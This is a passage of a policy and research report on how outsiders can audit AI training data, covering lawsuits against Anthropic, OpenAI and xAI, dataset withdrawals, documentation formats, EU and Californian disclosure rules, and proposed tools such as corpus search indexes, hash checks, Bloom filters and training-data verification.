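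A large publisher can test whether its work was in the training data more reliably than someone with a single photograph, because it can combine many weak results. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, half of them published and half similar drafts that it never put online. If the test sorts 52% of them correctly, the result is four standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The publisher could conclude that some of its articles were in the data but could not identify which ones. All these tests need detailed probabilities from the model, which commercial services often withhold.

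### Inspection by court order

A court can require a developer to hand over evidence. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, a judge found in 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. Downloading a book does not prove that a company trained on it, but the files and internal records are far better evidence than anything an outsider could get by prompting the model.

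Inspection can still go wrong when the developer controls the equipment. In the *New York Times*'s case against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched the training data on machines OpenAI provided. In November 2024 the newspaper told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of the experts' work, apparently by accident. OpenAI blamed a change the newspaper had asked it to make to the machines.

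Lawsuits are a poor substitute for audits in other ways. They happen only if someone knows enough to sue. Each side looks for evidence about its own claims, so experts searching for copied articles have no reason to measure hate speech or count text labeled with the wrong language. Confidentiality orders usually keep the raw data private, and a settlement can end a case before a trial makes more of it public.

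### The complaint against xAI

On 26 August 2026, a survivor of child sexual abuse sued xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in federal court in California. According to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images*, she claims that xAI trained Grok on pictures of her abuse and then reused abusive images Grok had made as training material. She wants to represent a class that could include thousands of people.

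Images of the survivor's abuse have circulated for about 20 years, so child-protection bodies have long had their hashes, or digital fingerprints. Her lawyers say the Canadian Centre for Child Protection used these hashes to identify AI-generated images of her on X, the social network connected to Grok, according to the Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*. The lawyers also cite Grok's terms of service, which treat posts on X as training material. They infer that the model had probably taken in any abuse images posted there during the past year, according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos to train* (2026).

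This evidence could all be accurate without proving the claim about training. Grok can alter pictures users upload, so someone may have given it an old abuse image and asked for a new version. The result would depict her even if the training data contained no picture of her. A fingerprint match may even fit that explanation better, since an edited copy is likely to look more like the original than a picture the model makes from what it learned. The terms of service show what xAI allows itself to use, but not which posts it used or what it filtered out first.

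xAI could test much of the claim by comparing the known hashes with its training files, as LAION did with its own table. If it has kept records of uploads, those could show whether a user supplied the original. Outsiders have neither, and xAI scored zero on both data measures in the transparency index.

Neither xAI nor its parent company, SpaceX, answered reporters' questions about the suit. Oregon and Virginia sued over Grok's sexual images in November, and Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes the company's reply to those cases. The company said such content "has no place on X or in Grok" and blamed users who had worked to get around its safeguards, but it did not address Grok's training data.

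AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026) reports that the survivor has also asked the court to order xAI to destroy any illegal material it holds. If the court agreed, the public would still have to rely on xAI, or on someone the court appointed, to say whether the material had been destroyed.

A similar claim about Stable Diffusion is much easier to assess. Another suit against xAI now also names Stability AI, alleging that the company released the model knowing that the model had been trained on child abuse images. CyberScoop could compare this allegation with Stanford's investigation of LAION-5B because that dataset was open. The investigation supports the claim that the images were in the dataset, but it doesn't support the claim that Stability AI knew, since the company released the model's first version more than a year before Stanford published its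 results.

### Withdrawn datasets and dead links

An open dataset can become unavailable at any time. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Rosas Hinostroza and colleagues, 2025) lists several withdrawals besides LAION-5B's. Books3, a collection of books that was part of The Pile, disappeared after legal challenges. The maker of GEITje, a Dutch language model, took it down to avoid a dispute over its training data. MATH, a widely used set of test questions, was removed from Hugging Face after a copyright notice. Researchers without copies could no longer repeat work that depended on the missing files.

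Audits of the original LAION-5B cannot be repeated exactly on its cleaned replacement, Re-LAION-5B. The new version lacks about 65 million rows, just over 1% of the original, and LAION removed many of them because their captions contained suspicious words. Birhane and colleagues found hateful captions in about a third of 1% of LAION-2B-en. A new count on the cleaned data could therefore be noticeably lower even if the original count was correct.

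Links also stop working while the table that lists them stays online. The September 2022 copy of LAION-400M contained 90.7% of the dataset's pairs, but only 46% of the addresses that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues sampled from the cleaned LAION-5B still returned an image. The rate was 45% for the English part and 47% for the other-language part. Because LAION-400M and LAION-5B are different datasets, the gap between 90.7% and 46% does not precisely measure how links decay over time, but most of the sampled images were no longer available to check.

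The loss matters most if the missing pictures differ from those that survive. The program FairFace classified 57% of the faces in the surviving English pictures as male. If the lost pictures had as many faces and only 45% of those were male, the original dataset would have had almost equal numbers of male and female faces. No evidence suggests so large a difference, but testing more of the working links could not rule it out.

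A copy of the images saved early would settle the matter, but sharing it would mean distributing other people's photographs and possibly illegal images. Text corpora such as C4 and FineWeb avoid this problem because they contain the text itself. LAION's captions avoid it too, because they are included in its tables.

### Whether audits punish openness

LAION published its data, and an audit led it to withdraw its main datasets for eight months. A company that trained on the same kind of pictures but kept them secret would have faced no such audit. Developers could reasonably conclude that they can avoid trouble by keeping their data secret. Wan and colleagues similarly argue that current copyright lawsuits discourage companies from saying what they trained on.

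Companies do have an incentive to keep their training data secret, but secrecy gives them only partial legal protection. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over books in a collection it had never published, and xAI must now defend itself in court. Openness may also have commercial rewards, since business customers may want to know what they are buying. IBM earned every available point on data in the index, and the four companies that sell mainly to businesses got about five times as many points as the others for how they built their models.

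Auditing open datasets less would be the wrong response. The abuse images were in LAION-5B before anyone looked for them, and the audit led to a cleaner version. Open datasets are treated unfairly because closed ones get no comparable check.

### Reasons for keeping data closed

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A filtering method can be valuable because it can improve a model without a better design, as FineWeb-Edu's classifier did when it raised test scores. Competitors could copy a published method for free. Releasing a corpus also republishes any personal information in it, such as the passports and children's medical details in CommonPool.

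Copyright is another obstacle to releasing training data. A developer may have a defence for training on a book but a much weaker one for distributing the whole book. Secrecy also makes the legal question harder to answer because, as *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) points out, outsiders cannot assess which copyrighted works a model used. A public table of links can also help people find illegal images, which is why LAION removed millions of harmless rows along with the suspected ones.

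These are strong reasons not to put the raw data online, but much weaker reasons for refusing to state how large a corpus is, which languages it contains, or whether anyone checked it against lists of known abuse images. Companies already make this kind of distinction when they disclose information about security. Eight of the 13 companies in the index describe how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for keeping other information private.

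### From open corpora to closed ones

Langlais and colleagues say that nearly all language models share the approach of GPT-3, which combined filtered Common Crawl text with other sources such as books. If so, audits of open corpora should reveal a good deal about the raw material of closed ones, because any developer who starts from Common Crawl will encounter the same pornography, mislabelled languages and exposed passwords. For closed models, though, the evidence that they share this approach is limited to what their developers have chosen to disclose, which in many cases is now very little.

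The content left after filtering is much less predictable. Mendu and colleagues found that the share of harmful sexual pages was about four times as large in raw Common Crawl as in C4. Deas and colleagues found that the share of African American Language was 200 times as large in RedPajama-v2 as in FineWeb-Edu, although both corpora come from Common Crawl. Because open corpora differ this much, researchers cannot assume that a percentage measured in one applies to a closed corpus.

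Broad patterns are more likely to carry over to closed datasets, especially when auditors find them in several datasets. Men outnumber women in LAION-400M and in both parts of LAION-5B, and mislabelling affects small languages in nearly every multilingual corpus that speakers have checked. A closed dataset built from the web probably has the same problems unless its makers worked to correct them. But a large company may have hired speakers of Lombard, or obtained hash lists from child-protection bodies, without disclosing it.

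Closed corpora also contain material that no open audit has covered. Langlais and colleagues report that recent models with published figures were trained on 14 trillion to 36 trillion tokens. FineWeb has 15 trillion, so even if the largest corpus included all of it, more than half of the training text would have to be from other sources or repeated. Developers also use licensed archives, text written by other models, and their own users' conversations and posts. Studies of Common Crawl reveal almost nothing about these sources, which include the posts on X at issue in the case against xAI.

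## Datasheets and laws that require disclosure

Outsiders who cannot inspect a training dataset have to rely on its makers' description of it. Researchers have proposed standard forms for these descriptions since 2018, and the European Union and California now require AI companies to publish a summary of their training data. One test of these forms and laws is whether they would have revealed three things that auditors found in open datasets: the links to abuse images in LAION-5B, the faces that CommonPool's blurring missed, and the filters that remove some groups' material more often than others'.

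### Four voluntary formats

*Datasheets for Datasets*, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018, proposed the best-known form of dataset documentation. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers describe each component's characteristics and recommended uses in a datasheet. Their datasheet has more than 50 questions about why the makers created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should use it for, and who distributes and maintains it. Some questions cover errors, offensive material and whether anyone could identify the people in the data. The makers answer in their own words. Gebru and colleagues did not want to automate the answers, because they hoped the questions would make people think about problems before releasing a dataset.

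Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language data in the same year. A data statement describes the language variety, the speakers, the people who labelled the data and the setting of the speech or writing. The format suits recorded interviews better than a web crawl, whose makers rarely know who wrote the pages. Often their only evidence about the language is the label from an automatic language identifier. If the identifier has labelled Serbian text as Bosnian, the data statement will probably repeat the mistake.

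Google researchers introduced data cards in 2022 for readers with different levels of expertise. A card starts with a short overview, followed by technical details and then the reasoning behind the dataset makers' choices.

In 2024, the industry consortium MLCommons released Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files, columns and licence so that search engines can find the dataset and programs can load it. It can also include a checksum for each file, which lets two auditors confirm that they have the same version. An optional extension adds fields for personal information and known biases. Programs can check whether these fields are filled in, but not whether the answers are true.

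### How completely people fill them in

Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou examined 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face in 2024. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had something in every recommended section, compared with only 7.9% of those for datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on biases, limitations and social effects contained the least text. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey of Hugging Face in which only 44.2% of models had a model card.

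These surveys mostly measure whether people wrote something, which is a low standard. In 2021, Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent showed how much a thorough datasheet can reveal by writing one for BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books that Google and OpenAI had used to train early language models. Its makers had never published a datasheet, so Bandy and Vincent had to examine the files themselves. Only 7,185 of the 11,038 books were unique, so 35% were repeats. Romance novels were heavily overrepresented, and the collection probably violated the copyright terms of many books.

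Bandy and Vincent used the datasheet's questions to decide what to look for, but they made their findings by examining the files. A dataset's creators could fill in the same datasheet without checking anything.

### CommonPool and MONET

CommonPool had a datasheet from the start. Its makers wrote that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset", as Hong and colleagues note, and the audit did find passports, credit cards and many résumés. But the warning didn't include any quantities, so users couldn't judge the risk from it. The makers could have estimated some quantities by inspecting a sample, as the auditors later did with a thousandth of the data.

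The published recall of the face detector, about 91%, was more useful for estimating the number of missed faces than the general warning about sensitive data. It implies that the detector misses roughly one real face for every ten it finds. Anyone could have counted the published face positions, subtracted the likely false alarms, and estimated how many faces were still visible. The estimate would have been rough, because the detector may work better or worse on the full dataset than in the test.

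*MONET*, the image dataset that the company Jasper released in 2026, includes more information of this kind. Each image comes with the number of faces that software detected, their positions, and the locations of features such as the eyes. A user can find or exclude pictures of people without running a detector, and an auditor can draw a sample of faces to check. But the counts do not show who is pictured, and the positions make faces easier to extract, as they do in CommonPool.

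The MONET team also published how many images most of its filters removed. For example, it dropped 1.29 million because they were missing from the cleaned version of LAION's dataset, and another 1.19 million because at least one nudity detector flagged them. It then inspected the 100 nearest neighbours of a small set of explicit images and found nothing harmful, but this is only weak evidence about more than 100 million images.

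Totals like these can't show whether a filter treats groups differently. MONET's first two filters required a minimum resolution and a minimum score from a program that rates how attractive images are. Together they kept about 91 million of roughly 2.85 billion images from the two largest sources, or 3%. With filters this strict, a small gap in pass rates could greatly change the balance between groups, but the published totals would be the same whichever group passed more often.

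### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". They must use an official form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what to disclose about each source:

| Source | What the developer must publish |
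|---|---|
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, and a general description of the others |
| Websites that it crawled | The crawlers' names, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top domains |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Its users' data | Whether it used any, and from which products |
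| Text or images generated by AI | Which models produced them |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images, that the developer used. Developers must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, "determined by the size of the content scraped". Small and medium-sized companies must list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

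Even a complete list could leave out most of the sites that individuals care about. A crawl of 10 million domains would produce a list of a million, but a family blog or a small school's website might easily be among the other nine million. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site, but this is voluntary. The list also covers only pages that the developer crawled or paid someone to crawl. The template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so a developer that uses it can name it without listing any of its websites.

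The rule is also unclear. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, pointed out that the top 10% could mean 10% of each type of content or 10% overall, and that the Commission had not explained how to measure size. The Commission's notice describes the list as a summary in "narrative form", but the template requires domain names.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, including models that anyone can download. Developers of older models have until 2 August 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the European Commission could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026, when it also gained powers to evaluate models and restrict their sale. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers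 from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. But the Commission has said the office will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, with no exception for small companies. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code requires a "high-level summary of the datasets used in the development of" each system. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the datasets contain personal information or copyrighted material, when the developer collected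 the data, and whether and why the developer cleaned it.

The law provides no official form and no penalties of its own. To enforce it, the state would probably have to sue under its general law against unfair competition.

### What OpenAI published under each law

OpenAI has published summaries under both the European and Californian laws, so the two can be compared to see how much the law affects what a company discloses. The European summary is *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The Californian one, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, covers all the company's systems in a few paragraphs.

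| | European summary | Californian summary |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Over 10 trillion tokens of text and over a billion images | "Trillions of tokens" in all |
| Public datasets named | Common Crawl | None |
| Websites named | None | None |
| Dates | Crawled pages from about March 2013 to May 2026 | Collection began in about 2018 |
| Personal information | Filters "reduce" it | Some data "may include" it |
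| Illegal content | Measures "may include" hash matching | Not mentioned |

The European summary is more informative, though parts of it are hard to interpret. It appears to date some of OpenAI's crawling to 2013, but the company did not exist until December 2015. OpenAI may have obtained those pages from someone else or given the dates of the pages rather than of the crawl, but it does not explain.

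OpenAI also states that it used public datasets of images, video and audio, but the only large dataset it names is Common Crawl, which it lists as a source of text. If its list is complete, no dataset supplied more than 3% of the images it took from public datasets, so those images must have come from at least 34 datasets. The same would be true of video and audio. This is possible, but surprising, because a single open dataset can contain billions of images.

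The template calls for the top domains, but OpenAI describes types of site, such as "legal and government resources". Google's summary for Gemma 4, a model that anyone can download, similarly mentions "educational, government, legal, and research sectors". A newspaper or a photographer could not learn from either answer whether the company had crawled their site. The advocacy group Open Future had predicted in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* that different companies would publish nearly identical lists of domains, but nobody can test that prediction without the lists.

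### How many developers comply

Blankvoort and colleagues looked in January 2026 for training-data summaries published under the EU AI Act. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as a summary under the Act.

They scored these five documents on up to 242 criteria, such as whether a field contained the required information and whether a reader could understand it. Each criterion earned 0, 0.5 or 1, and important ones counted for more. Apertus, a Swiss public model, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33% and 25%. Microsoft had answered a question about public data by writing that it follows the laws on personal information.

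Like the transparency index, these scores mostly do not measure whether the answers are true. Developers with simple sources can also score well without revealing much. Bria, an image company, scored 87% and 95%, but it uses only licensed data, about which the template requires very little information.

The prospect of enforcement seems to have made a difference. The template requires a summary by the time a model goes on the market. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but the first version of the summary covering it, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), is dated 2 July 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the Commission could start issuing fines.

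By the time enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, the research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as still missing. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that "no provider has indicated which specific websites they crawl" and that some companies, including Mistral, had not named their crawlers. In the lab's running list of grades, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the Chinese company DeepSeek got D+ on both measures for its V4 model, and Midjourney got D and D+.

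The Californian summaries are even vaguer. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to do the same. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) follows the law's list of topics point by point, but under "sources and owners" it mentions only publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets.

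### Whether the laws would have revealed the auditors' findings

Both laws apply to the developers of models or systems, so neither would have required LAION or the makers of CommonPool to disclose anything just for publishing a dataset. A company that got more than 3% of its public images from LAION-5B would have had to name the dataset in the summary required by the European law. After Thiel's audit, people could have used those summaries to identify which models had used the dataset.

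Disclosure under these laws would not have revealed the abuse images beforehand. The European template has a field for illegal content, but it requires only a "general description" of the measures taken and describes such measures as "advisable". A developer does not have to state how many illegal files it found or which lists it checked. LAION could have completed the field truthfully by describing the filter that failed. OpenAI states that its measures "may include" hash matching, which does not confirm that it used hash matching on GPT-6 Astra's data. The Californian law does not include illegal content among the topics that developers must cover.

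The laws would not have revealed the missed faces either. California requires developers to disclose whether their data include personal information, but an answer of "may include" has the same weakness as CommonPool's "highly likely". Neither law requires developers to report an error rate for the tools that are supposed to remove such information.

The European template requires less disclosure about unequal filtering than the Californian law. Its field on removing illegal content excludes "data selection practices", such as filters that make a model more capable, so it doesn't cover the quality filters that auditors found to favour some subjects and groups. California requires developers to describe how they clean their data and why. OpenAI responded that it uses "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy. Even a detailed description of a filter would not show whom it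 affects.

The laws help outsiders decide which audits are relevant to a closed model. OpenAI has confirmed that some of GPT-6 Astra's text came from Common Crawl, so audits of that archive describe part of the model's raw material. But the AI Accountability Lab points out that outsiders can't look up the pages when a disclosure names Common Crawl but not the particular crawls.

### Trade secrets and cost

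xAI has challenged AB 2013 in federal court. It argues that the law is too vague, forces the company to speak, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), xAI told the court that developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data and that the law would "gut the AI industry". It later argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

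In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). He applied intermediate scrutiny, a free-speech test that requires the state to show that a law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He also wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

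xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief it filed in support of the law, arguing that large companies control what the public can learn about these systems. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

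The trade-secret objection is reasonable for some details. A list of the obscure websites used to train a model in chemistry could save a competitor months of work. But the summaries published so far contain nothing that specific, and California says xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to reveal. The European template already protects the most valuable information, since developers do not have to disclose the proportions of their sources and report the total size only as one of three ranges. The top range for text, over 10 trillion tokens, would include both FineWeb and a corpus twice as large.

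The cost of complying with a disclosure law depends on what the law requires. California legislators have also been considering AB 412, which would make developers identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) argues that nobody could comply, because the necessary information often does not exist. This is a strong objection to requiring a list of every work in a web crawl, where most pages don't name a copyright owner. A list of domains is far easier to produce, because a crawler needs a page's address to fetch it. Small developers also published European summaries months before the largest companies did, so cost is unlikely to explain the largest companies' delay, though projects that use open data have fewer sources to describe.

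A developer could easily produce most of the figures that would have revealed what the auditors found. It could report how many files matched a list of known abuse images, what share of faces its detector missed in a test, and how many pages in each language a filter kept. None of these figures would help a rival much. Pass rates by race or gender would take more work and be less reliable, because software would first have to guess those attributes.

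Developers have a stronger reason to avoid such figures, because a published count of abuse images could become evidence in a lawsuit. A law that requires them to report only what they already know gives them a reason not to check for these images. Requiring them both to check and to report the result would remove that incentive.

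## Proposals to give outsiders access to training data

Disclosure laws give outsiders only the developer's own description of its data. Researchers and legislators have proposed several ways for outsiders to check that description or learn what it leaves out. Some proposals would let an auditor read the whole corpus, while others would provide only a yes-or-no answer.

### Public search engines

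Reading many terabytes from start to finish for every search would be far too slow, so search tools sort the text in advance. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the corpus "to be or not to be", the word positions are listed in the order 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. Word 6 comes first because the text from there on is just "be", and word 2 comes next because its text starts with "be or".

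All copies of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so "to be" takes up the last two places. The program finds the first and last copies by repeatedly halving the list, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, and calculates the count from their positions. A corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens needs only about 40 halvings, because 2⁴⁰ is roughly 1.1 trillion.

The index, however, takes up more space than the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) shrank it by storing only every 32nd entry of the list and a compressed, rearranged copy of the corpus, from which the program works out the other entries. This makes searches slower. A Swiss team used Elasticsearch instead. They had already indexed part of FineWeb-2 with it, and in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) indexed more than half of the training text for Apertus,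 the Swiss public model.

| Index | Text covered | Size compared with the text | Work to build it | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram, on RedPajama | 1.4 trillion tokens | 3.5 times | 2 days on one machine | Exact phrases, in under 0.02 seconds on average |
| Infini-gram mini | 46 terabytes | 0.44 times | 50 days on one machine | Exact phrases, in 0.4 seconds if short and up to 25 if long |
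| Apertus | 8.6 trillion tokens | 1.1 to 2.8 times | 7,741 machine-hours, including trials and searches | Phrases, misspellings and combinations |

Indexing takes far less computing power than training. The Apertus team's indexing used less than 0.1% as much as training the model. If a machine like the one Xu's team used rents for $15 an hour, which is a guess, 50 days would cost about $18,000. Xu's team estimates that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days, which would cost about $430,000 at the same rate, plus storage.

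Xu and colleagues used their index to look for leaked test questions. They counted a passage as leaked if at least 80% of its 50-character stretches appeared in a corpus. By that rule, 40.1% of the passages they checked from SQuAD, a reading test, had leaked into the filtered web corpus DCLM-baseline.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, which traces passages in a model's answer back to its training data. For each word in the answer, the tool finds where the text from that word onward would fall in a sorted list of the training text. One of the two neighbouring entries must share the longest opening with it, so one search finds the longest passage starting at that word that appears word for word in the training data. The tool keeps the passages made up of the rarest words and shows up to ten source documents for each. It covers all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for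 OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI's open model, and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

The OLMoTrace team points out that a match does not prove that the model learned the passage from that document. Small changes can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables in code made the tool much worse at finding the originals of longer snippets.

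These indexes cover only text, and an auditor must know what to search for. A novelist can use them to check whether a chapter is in the corpus, but no one can use them to measure what share of the corpus is hateful.

A stalker can use the same search box to look for someone's address. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace could make personal information easier to find. A host could block searches that look like phone numbers, but anyone with a copy of an open corpus can build an unrestricted index. Xu's team indexed the Pile in only 1.3 machine-days. Removing personal details before release is safer, and developers can use an index to find them.

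### Supervised access for researchers

Most developers will not put their corpora online, but they could let selected researchers inspect them under supervision. The nearest legal model is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request non-public internal data from large online platforms and search engines. The rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025).

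*The Great Data Standoff* (2025) describes the procedure. After a researcher applies, the regulator in the EU country where the company is based decides how the company should provide the data and sends the company a request. The company can propose changes, and the two sides can go to mediation. The research must help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, a broad term that includes the spread of illegal content. Researchers outside Europe can also apply if they work for a non-profit institution, as *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) explains.

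The EU's AI Act gives researchers no similar right to see training data. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues for including civil society in the EU's system of AI audits. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that OpenAI now has a duty to give researchers data for ChatGPT's search function. But the designation does not cover ChatGPT's conversational function, according to Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*.

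A researcher could argue that the two parts are inseparable, because the same model writes up the search results. The Act's preamble mentions training data, but as something regulators might request about systems that moderate content, recommend it or choose advertising. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), so researchers have had almost no time to try the argument.

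Auditors with supervised access to a whole corpus could repeat most of the studies done on open corpora. They would still depend on the company to supply the complete corpus, and other researchers could not check the results on their own copies. Experience with platforms suggests that access would also be slow. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who took part in an 18-month pilot of Article 40, reports that significant barriers remain.

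A much smaller version, with access only to a random sample, would answer many of the same questions. A sample of 1,000 documents is enough to estimate any percentage to within about three points, and a few people could read it in a secure room. The company would first fix a numbered list of its documents, and the regulator would then pick the numbers, so the company could not choose flattering pages.

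Auditors may also grow too close to the companies that give them access. *Post-Post-API Age* refers to "independence by permission", a problem that arises when a platform can screen the people who want to study it. Article 40 reduces this risk for internal data by having a regulator approve the researchers. A rule for training data could do the same, and could also prevent companies from vetoing publication.

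### Checks by child-protection organisations

Ordinary researchers cannot inspect child abuse images, even in a secure room. Instead, a child-protection organisation could compare its list of hashes (digital fingerprints) of known abuse images with hashes of a company's training images, as LAION and its partners did for LAION-5B. The training images would never leave the company. An MD5 hash, a common type, is 16 bytes long, so hashes of all 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B would take up about 94 gigabytes, which fits on many phones.

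The organisation could publish the number of matches, the size of its list and the date. As with LAION's own count, zero matches would not mean the corpus was clean.

In April 2024, companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI promised to look for abuse images in their training data and remove them, under principles that Thorn helped to write. Under that promise, the companies check their own data. A check by an outside child-protection organisation would be more credible, though these organisations also have ties to the industry. The Internet Watch Foundation gets much of its money from member companies, and Thorn sells detection software. If the organisation doing the check had to publish every result in a fixed format, it would be harder to withhold unfavourable ones.

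### A lookup that answers yes or no

*Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) proposed that developers publish a Bloom filter, a compact record of a corpus that anyone can check a text against. People could then check whether the corpus contains their blog posts without seeing the corpus itself.

The filter starts as a long row of zeros. The developer cuts the corpus into chunks of 50 characters. For each chunk, several hash functions pick positions in the row, and the program sets those positions to 1. To check a string, the program computes its positions the same way. If any of them is still 0, the string is certainly not one of the chunks. If all are 1, it probably is, although other chunks may have set those positions by chance.

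With *b* bits of storage per chunk, the lowest rate of false matches is about 0.62 to the power *b*. Marone and Van Durme used about 14 bits per chunk for The Pile, which gives a rate of roughly one in 1,000. The filter takes 27 gigabytes, about 3% of the corpus's size.

Nobody checking a text knows where the chunks began, so the program tries every 50-character stretch of it. A text needs at least 99 characters to be sure of containing a whole chunk. It then has 50 stretches, and the chance that at least one matches falsely is

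1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%.

A single match is therefore fairly weak evidence. A longer text should produce several matches exactly 50 characters apart, which would rarely happen by chance.

Marone and Van Durme built filters for The Pile and The Stack that let people check whether a given text is in the corpus, and *StarCoder* (2023) describes a public lookup for that model's training data. The Pile and The Stack were already open, but a company could use the same method to answer such queries without releasing its corpus. The lookup would work for a short story or a long post, but not for a name, a password or most captions. It also can't reveal anything that the person asking does not already have.

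A lookup reveals less private information than a search engine would, but it still reveals some. Suppose a clinic's letters differ only in the patient's name and diagnosis, and both fall within one chunk. Someone who knew the name could try one diagnosis after another until the filter returned a match. Rebuilding a whole document is much harder, because an attacker who has one chunk must guess the next 50 characters all at once.

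### Proving which data a model learned from

Every check so far relies on the developer to show the data it used. A dishonest developer could submit a clean corpus for inspection and train on another one.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, devised ways to catch this. The developer gives a trusted auditor the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The method has three main parts:

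- The developer computes a hash from the whole dataset and uses it to set the model's random starting point and the order of the documents. Changing one character would produce a completely different order, so the developer cannot easily invent another dataset afterwards that fits the same model.
- The auditor tests whether each checkpoint remembers the documents that the model had supposedly just seen. Memorisation is the model's average error on documents kept out of training, minus its error on the document in question. It should jump immediately after the model trains on that document.
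- The auditor repeats short stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

With 1% of the documents, the new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the training, not counting any repeated training. Choi and colleagues tried the method on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They found the memory effect was clearer in larger models, though the largest they report had only about a billion parameters.

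Undeclared extra data is the hardest to catch, because an auditor can't test whether a model has memorized documents the auditor doesn't know about. Large additions make the model change unusually fast between checkpoints, but smaller ones may show up only when the auditor repeats the right stretch of training. The GPT-2 run had 18 stretches between checkpoints. An auditor who repeated three at random would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one with hidden data if the developer had hidden data in nine of them, but only a 17% chance if the developer had hidden it in one.

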